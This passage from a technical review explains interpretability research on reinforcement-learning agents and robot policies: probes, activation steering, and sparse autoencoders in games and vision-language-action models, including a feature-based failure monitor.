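Each edit caused the failures that its label predicts and hardly any others. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is only a minor exception, because enemies can turn around. Specific mistakes like these, and like the path through the wall in Sokoban, are better evidence for a label than a lower score.

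Removing the direction only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It raised buzzsaw failures by about 12.4 percentage points, while hiding the saws raised them by 31.8, so the edit had about 39 per cent of the full effect. Repeating the procedure increased this to about 50 per cent at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The network has no connections that skip a layer, so all the agent's information about a buzzsaw has to pass through the third convolutional layer. Whatever the buzzsaw feature didn't carry must have been in other directions in that layer, perhaps as responses to parts of the saw. The feature had a clean label and a strong, specific effect, but it was only one part of a wider code.

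### Adding a direction

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) showed that editing a policy network's activity can steer an agent to new places in a maze. Others had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights, with PPO to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right anyway.

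About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels seemed to mark the cheese's position. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the agent's most probable action at the square where it had to choose between cheese and corner changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action still changed in 11 per cent, so the channels carried a little information besides the cheese's position.

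Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this effect by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one cheese-tracking channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracked cheese in ways they hadn't found, as the CoinRun agent did with buzzsaws.

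They also built directions by subtraction, with no probe and no labels. The "cheese vector" is the layer's activity with the cheese in the maze minus its activity in the same maze without it:

c = a(maze with cheese) − a(maze without cheese)

a′ = a + αc

With α = −1, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, but with α = +1 its behavior barely changed. A second vector, from a maze altered so that its reachable top-right point was higher up, had the opposite asymmetry. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. So adding a direction and subtracting it don't always have equal and opposite effects. Saturation might explain why α = +1 had little effect, since an agent that already responds fully to the cheese has little room to respond more.

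Bush and colleagues used their probes' own weights to change the Sokoban agent's plan. At a chosen square, they added the weights for a class to the 32 activations:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the trained probes' weights for "never" along the short route and for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

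| Layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights pushed the agent off its usual path about three times in ten, so doing that is evidently not very hard. The box results in the third layer are more convincing because random weights hardly ever worked there. They also show again that a probe's accuracy doesn't measure influence. Box pushes were easier to decode in the second layer than in the third (an average F1 of 0.93 against 0.87), but editing the third layer changed the route more often.

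Another test used levels in which the agent always blocked a corridor and failed when it acted immediately. Adding the right directions let it solve some of these levels without extra time to compute. This is hard to explain as mere disruption, because damage doesn't usually make an agent solve puzzles it otherwise fails.

### Where intervention falls short

An edit can produce activity that the network never produces by itself. In the toy population code, a probe that weights all four units equally would learn the coin direction (½, ½, −½, −½). Adding it to a clear path, 0101, gives (½, 1½, −½, ½). Units 1 and 2 now sum to 2, so the agent's readout indicates a coin, as intended. But units 2 and 4 also sum to 2, so the layer still represents a clear path, and unit 3 has a negative activation, which is impossible for a rectified unit. We may learn little about how a large network normally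 works from how the rest of it responds to such a state. Bush and colleagues found that edits in Sokoban failed both when they were too weak and when they were too strong, and they attributed the second kind of failure to such unnatural activity.

A failed edit is also ambiguous. If we follow the other toy probe and change only units 3 and 4, the agent's coin readout doesn't change, because the agent reads the coin's presence from units 1 and 2. Similarly, the two agents in Allchin's experiment that stayed at the random level may have ignored the state or read it along a direction that his probe missed, and he doesn't claim that they didn't use it.

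It helps to check whether the directions a probe uses overlap with those the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this with learned sparse features. Switching off features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output much more often than switching off the same number that only the probe used. Many of the features the probe weighted had little influence on behaviour.

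Probes also require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, and interventions don't remove this limitation. Bush and colleagues probed for planned steps and box pushes because these are natural things to plan in Sokoban. If the agent also tracks something else, those probes won't reveal it.

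## Can a population code be rewritten as a sparse one after training?

A sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's recorded activations can rewrite them as a few active features without changing the agent. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels, so it may find facts that nobody thought to look for. But it produces a sparse description even if the agent doesn't compute with anything like those features, so researchers need separate evidence that the agent uses them.

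### From activations to features

The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each feature i has a direction uᵢ of length 1 in the layer. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up these directions, each in proportion to its feature's activation:

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ uᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss over many recorded activations:

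loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature activity. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse.

In the earlier example, two units represent a coin as (2, 1) and an enemy as (1, 2). The encoder can use the two weighted sums that tell the objects apart, 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁, as its features. After rescaling, the decoder can rebuild the coin, the enemy and the two together exactly. It could do the same if the features were the two units themselves, so the choice between these solutions depends on the total feature activity.

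| Features | Coin | Enemy | Coin and enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two original units | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Coin, enemy | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Coin, enemy, "coin with enemy" | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.24 |

The autoencoder's loss is lower with coin and enemy features than with the original units, as intended. If the dictionary (the full set of features) is large enough, the autoencoder can lower the loss further by adding a feature for the coin and enemy together, even though the layer represents that combination as a plain sum of the two. The features it finds therefore depend on the size of the dictionary and on how often objects occur together.

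The penalty also makes feature activations too small. When a coin appears alone, the loss is lowest with the coin feature at 2.24 − λ/2 instead of 2.24. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations, so k sets the number of active features.

The feature layer is larger than the original layer because of superposition. The readout that recovered three colours from two units was an encoder of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models and reported that, by an automatic measure, its features were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods.

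### Ms. Pac-Man and the number of live features

For *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained 24 DQN agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man for 20,000 games each. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411. DuPlessie then trained a separate TopK autoencoder, with 2,048 features and k = 50, on the 512 units of each agent's last hidden layer.

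About 70 to 85 per cent of the features were dead in 2,500 test games. In 17 of the 24 autoencoders, fewer than 512 features were live, so the nominally larger feature layer was effectively smaller than the layer it described. Dead features also mean that the live ones are active more often, because 50 must be active in every frame. With 400 live features, each is active in 12.5 per cent of frames on average, and DuPlessie considers features active in more than roughly 10 per cent of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

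The best agents tended to have a moderate, fairly consistent number of live features, while agents with very few or very many tended to score lower. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in score (p = 0.015). DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be approaching the "true" number of features the game requires.

That interpretation needs more support than 24 agents and one dictionary size can give. A true number should stay about the same when the dictionary doubles, k changes, or the training recipe changes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which trains autoencoders on robot models, adds a loss term that trains inactive or little-used features to reconstruct the remaining error. This term could revive some of the dead features in the Ms. Pac-Man autoencoders without any change in the agents.

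Some features were easy to understand. Feature 748 was active in 8 per cent of frames, most strongly when the agent was leaving the bottom right corner after collecting a power-up. Ablating it raised the values of moving down and right, so the feature normally steers the agent away from an area where it has already collected many of the points. Feature 63, however, was active both when the agent was heading for a power-up in the top right corner and when it was chasing a ghost. Most of the dictionary was unused, so the autoencoder had room to separate these two situations, although a mixture like this usually suggests that the dictionary is too small.

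*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie's earlier study of one such agent, calculated each feature's effect on the action values exactly. This was possible because only one set of weights W lies between the last hidden layer and the action values, so a feature with activation fᵢ and direction uᵢ adds fᵢWuᵢ to them. Feature 55 was active when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It favoured continuing left or turning up and discouraged turning back.

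Replacing x with its reconstruction x̂ changes the action values by W(x̂ − x). The agent chooses differently if this change reverses the order of its two best actions, which even a tiny error can do when their values are nearly equal.

Rewriting a layer can also make it harder to read. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained autoencoders on the 32 activations at each square of the board, in a network like the one whose channels Taufeeque and colleagues labelled by hand. The autoencoders' features for actions scored worse on F1 than the network's own channels, by an average of 5.9 per cent. If single channels already represent the plan, researchers should try those channels first.

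### Making the features predict the action

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that also had to reproduce the agent's action scores. Their agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), sorting nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the game accepts or rejects each move. There are two possible rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both, so one well-chosen move reveals which rule applies.

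The agent is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads the board and up to eight earlier attempts as a sequence of tokens. It first imitated moves from a script and then learned from reward. Its weights were fixed during the tests, so when it switched to the other rule after a rejection, it must have been using the history in its input.

The autoencoder's loss has three terms:

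loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β Σᵢ fᵢ + α ‖G(f) − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the list of the agent's action scores, G is a linear readout that predicts them from the features, and α is 0.1. Suppose a layer's activity varies by 10 along a direction that affects nothing and by 0.1 along a direction that determines the bucket. Ignoring the second direction adds only about 0.01 to the squared error, so an ordinary autoencoder might leave it out. The third term penalises that omission because G can't predict the action scores without the second direction.

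The third term also makes the results weaker evidence about the agent. It trains the features to carry information about the chosen bucket, so the autoencoder finds bucket features partly because of this term. Training the same autoencoder with α = 0 would show how much the term contributes.

Tan and colleagues tested the features on 10,000 held-out samples. For each concept, such as "the agent chooses a star", they selected every feature that, when active, was correct at least 80 per cent of the time. Recall is the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one selected feature was active. Group precision is the share of decisions where at least one selected feature was active in which the concept was present.

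| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive because combining features also combines their errors. Suppose ten features each fire on the same 80 correct decisions and on 20 wrong ones that no other feature fires on. Each has a precision of 0.8, but there are 280 decisions on which at least one fires, and only 80 of those are correct. In the actual results, the bucket groups were wrong about half the time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that combining features this way can hide redundancy.

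The individual features are more informative. One is active at the start of a game when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing between two rules. Another is active when the agent sends a square to bucket 2, and those moves consistently succeed. However, the autoencoder was not used during play, so these results show which features accompany the strategy but not whether the agent needs them.

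### Many positions for one movement

Researchers have more reason to expect superposition in language models and vision-language-action models, because these models handle very varied content and their residual stream has no privileged basis. These models also have separate activations for each token. In a robot model, a token can be a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or part of the coming movement, and researchers have to decide whether to analyse each position separately or average the activations across positions.

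Averaging a model's activity across positions before reconstructing it can make a robot fail at most of its tasks. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 autoencoders on five robot models and replaced the models' activity with the reconstructions while the robots acted. When they reconstructed each position separately, a model called π0.5 completed 81 per cent of its simulated tasks. When they first averaged the 50 positions for the coming movement, it completed 3 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 80 to 7 per cent, while SmolVLA stayed at about 67 per cent and X-VLA rose from 51 to 80 per cent.

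According to Grant and colleagues, averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. This loss was not visible in the reconstruction score for π0.5, where the averaged autoencoder still explained more than 95 per cent of the variance. In OpenVLA-OFT, averaging made the model collapse when they replaced the activity with the reconstruction, but not when they wrote the reconstruction back as a residual.

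Small errors can be just as damaging without any averaging. The original OpenVLA chooses its movements from a fixed set of steps, so a slightly wrong activation can make it choose the wrong step. Inserting an autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced its success rate to zero. Even when the reconstruction score is good, the agent therefore also has to be tested while it runs on the reconstructed activations.

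Ablating a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that several features carry the same concept redundantly. If so, the autoencoder has replaced a population code over units with a smaller population code over features. But in most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, at least 40 per cent of the ablations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. These failures were general, so they are little help in working out what a feature means.

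A feature labelled as an object can also partly encode the object's usual place. If a bowl always stood in the same spot during training, a "bowl" feature might partly mean "reach for that spot". To separate object from place, Grant and colleagues recorded a physical robot's activity during one task, moved that task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and inserted the recorded activity during another task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording and missed its new position. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object.

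Other studies, such as *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, search an autoencoder's features for patterns linked to success or failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they accompany clean successes or one type of failure. These associations may be consequences of the failure, because a robot that has dropped an object also sees a different scene. Suppressing features is a stronger test. Grant and colleagues report that *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) suppressed features aligned to behavioural events, which made OpenVLA and π0.5 succeed less often.

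Researchers have also begun to use features when training models that act by producing text. *SAEPO* (2026) trains an autoencoder before reinforcement learning, keeps it fixed, and uses its features to help decide how much credit each token receives. This could make learning more efficient, but it doesn't by itself explain why a trained agent chose an action.

### Naming features and testing the names

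*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that names features and uses them to explain failures. For OpenVLA, its dictionary has 16,384 features for a layer of 4,096 activations, and about 50 features are active at a position. In one group of tasks, the reconstruction did not account for 22 per cent of the variance at unseen starting positions.

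The researchers fixed a list of concepts before looking at any features. Some describe the present state, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others the next action, such as "the gripper closes". A feature is given a concept's name if that concept is true in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes.

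This rule favours precision over completeness. If a feature fires 100 times and the gripper is about to close in 93 of those cases, the feature passes even if the gripper closes 1,000 times in all. An observer can usually trust the feature when it fires, but can infer little when it doesn't.

The controls are the strongest part of the naming experiment. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to the raw activations, random directions, shuffled labels, the units of OpenVLA's feed-forward layers, and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the model. On OpenVLA, none of these controls produced a name that held, so the names depended on what the model had learned.

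For π0.5 in simulation, the dictionary yielded 42 to 53 named concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw activations and 8 to 11 for random directions. The advantage was smaller in the action expert (the part that generates movements) of a third model, LingBot-VLA. In a pot-lifting task, the dictionary yielded 28 named decision concepts and the raw activations 25. Activity in the action expert is already close to the movement it produces, so the dictionary has less to separate.

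To test whether the model acts through a named feature, the researchers held the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while a simulated robot worked on a new task. They compared this with a random direction of the same size and with a direction fitted to labels, as a probe would be. The table shows the share of steps in which the robot made the named movement, for four of the 14 concepts they tested on OpenVLA.

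| Task group and movement | No change | One feature | Random direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, along +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

For 12 of the 14 concepts, a single feature raised the share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. The exceptions are the two downward movements in the table, for which the fitted direction worked much better. So features learned without labels can control specific movements in OpenVLA, but a researcher with labels can do at least as well with a simpler method.

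On π0.5, the feature names gave the correct axis of movement but the wrong sign. Holding the "+x" feature high reduced the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. Directions from supervised probes also pointed slightly against the direction that causes the movement, so the reversal isn't specific to the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that it comes from how π0.5 encodes decisions, and that the name still identifies the right quantity. For steering the robot, however, these names are worse than no names because their sign is wrong.

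### From features to an explanation of failure

MIND's monitor records, for every named feature, whether it is on, how often it has been on over three recent periods, and how often it has switched. These numbers form a list z, and a linear model turns them into a failure score s. Its difference from the average score of a successful attempt divides exactly among the entries:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

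Suppose the feature for "bowl grasped" is usually on 60 per cent of the time at this stage, and its weight is −2. If it has never come on, it adds 1.2 to the failure score. The monitor ranks the concepts by these contributions, and a language model writes a short explanation from the record. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is on while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is still off, the explanation would be that the robot decided to close the gripper too early.

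Ahmed and colleagues compared this monitor with one that used all the layer's activations. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. For π0.5 in simulation, the two monitors were effectively tied, at 0.991 with named features and 0.988 with all activations. At the chosen alarm threshold, the monitor with named features caught 99 per cent of failures, compared with 95 per cent for the other, and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successes, compared with 6 per cent. It raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25.

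Detecting a failure was much easier than explaining it. The explanation matched the simulator's failure type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't distinguish some kinds of failure. On a physical robot, the main monitors' results were too uncertain to rule out chance, partly because the operator stopped most failing attempts after about two seconds.

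### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

Two autoencoders can describe the same layer about equally well with different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on a language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of them were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders depended more on the starting weights than those with an activity penalty. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activity, without assuming they are a complete list of the features the model itself uses.

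MIND's features were more stable. Two dictionaries for OpenVLA shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features, and 73 per cent of the shared ones had the same name. The overlap was measured only on features that had passed a demanding test, in a smaller dictionary trained with an activity penalty, so it doesn't contradict the result for Llama. It suggests that researchers should put more trust in features that reappear across dictionaries.

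*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. When probes could use five features at a time, the frozen versions scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower. A version that allowed small adjustments to the decoder closely matched the fully trained ones in reconstruction and sometimes did better. High scores on these standard measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful directions. More demanding tests include MIND's comparison with random directions under the same naming rule and checking whether a feature changes behaviour.

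Researchers also disagree about how many features are general. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features for movements and objects, but also many that respond only to particular training episodes. They report that fine-tuning on small datasets increases this memorisation, while larger datasets promote general features. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the study classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. They attribute these low counts to the study's use of averaged positions and hand-chosen names, and argue that MIND finds many general features.

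The two results for OpenVLA are more similar than they appear. In each group of tasks, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features had names that still applied at new starting positions, which is also fewer than one in 200. Other features may be general in ways MIND's list of concepts doesn't cover. So a dictionary can contain dozens of reliable features even when most of its features remain unexplained.

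Simple linear methods remain a serious alternative to autoencoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* found directions for speed and movement in the models' feed-forward layers and used them to steer simulated and physical robots without training an autoencoder. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues studied how well linear methods separate features relevant to action. Grant and colleagues report that this approach changed the grasp and the choice of object in π0.5.

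On MIND's physical robot, linear probes found every concept on the list in both parts of π0.5. In the part that processes images and instructions, at the position the researchers examined, the dictionary had named features for only 14 concepts in one task and six in the other. Both methods needed labels, the probes to find each concept and MIND to name its features. Compared with probes, an autoencoder could be most useful for finding facts that aren't on anyone's list, but MIND's naming rule leaves the features for those facts unnamed.
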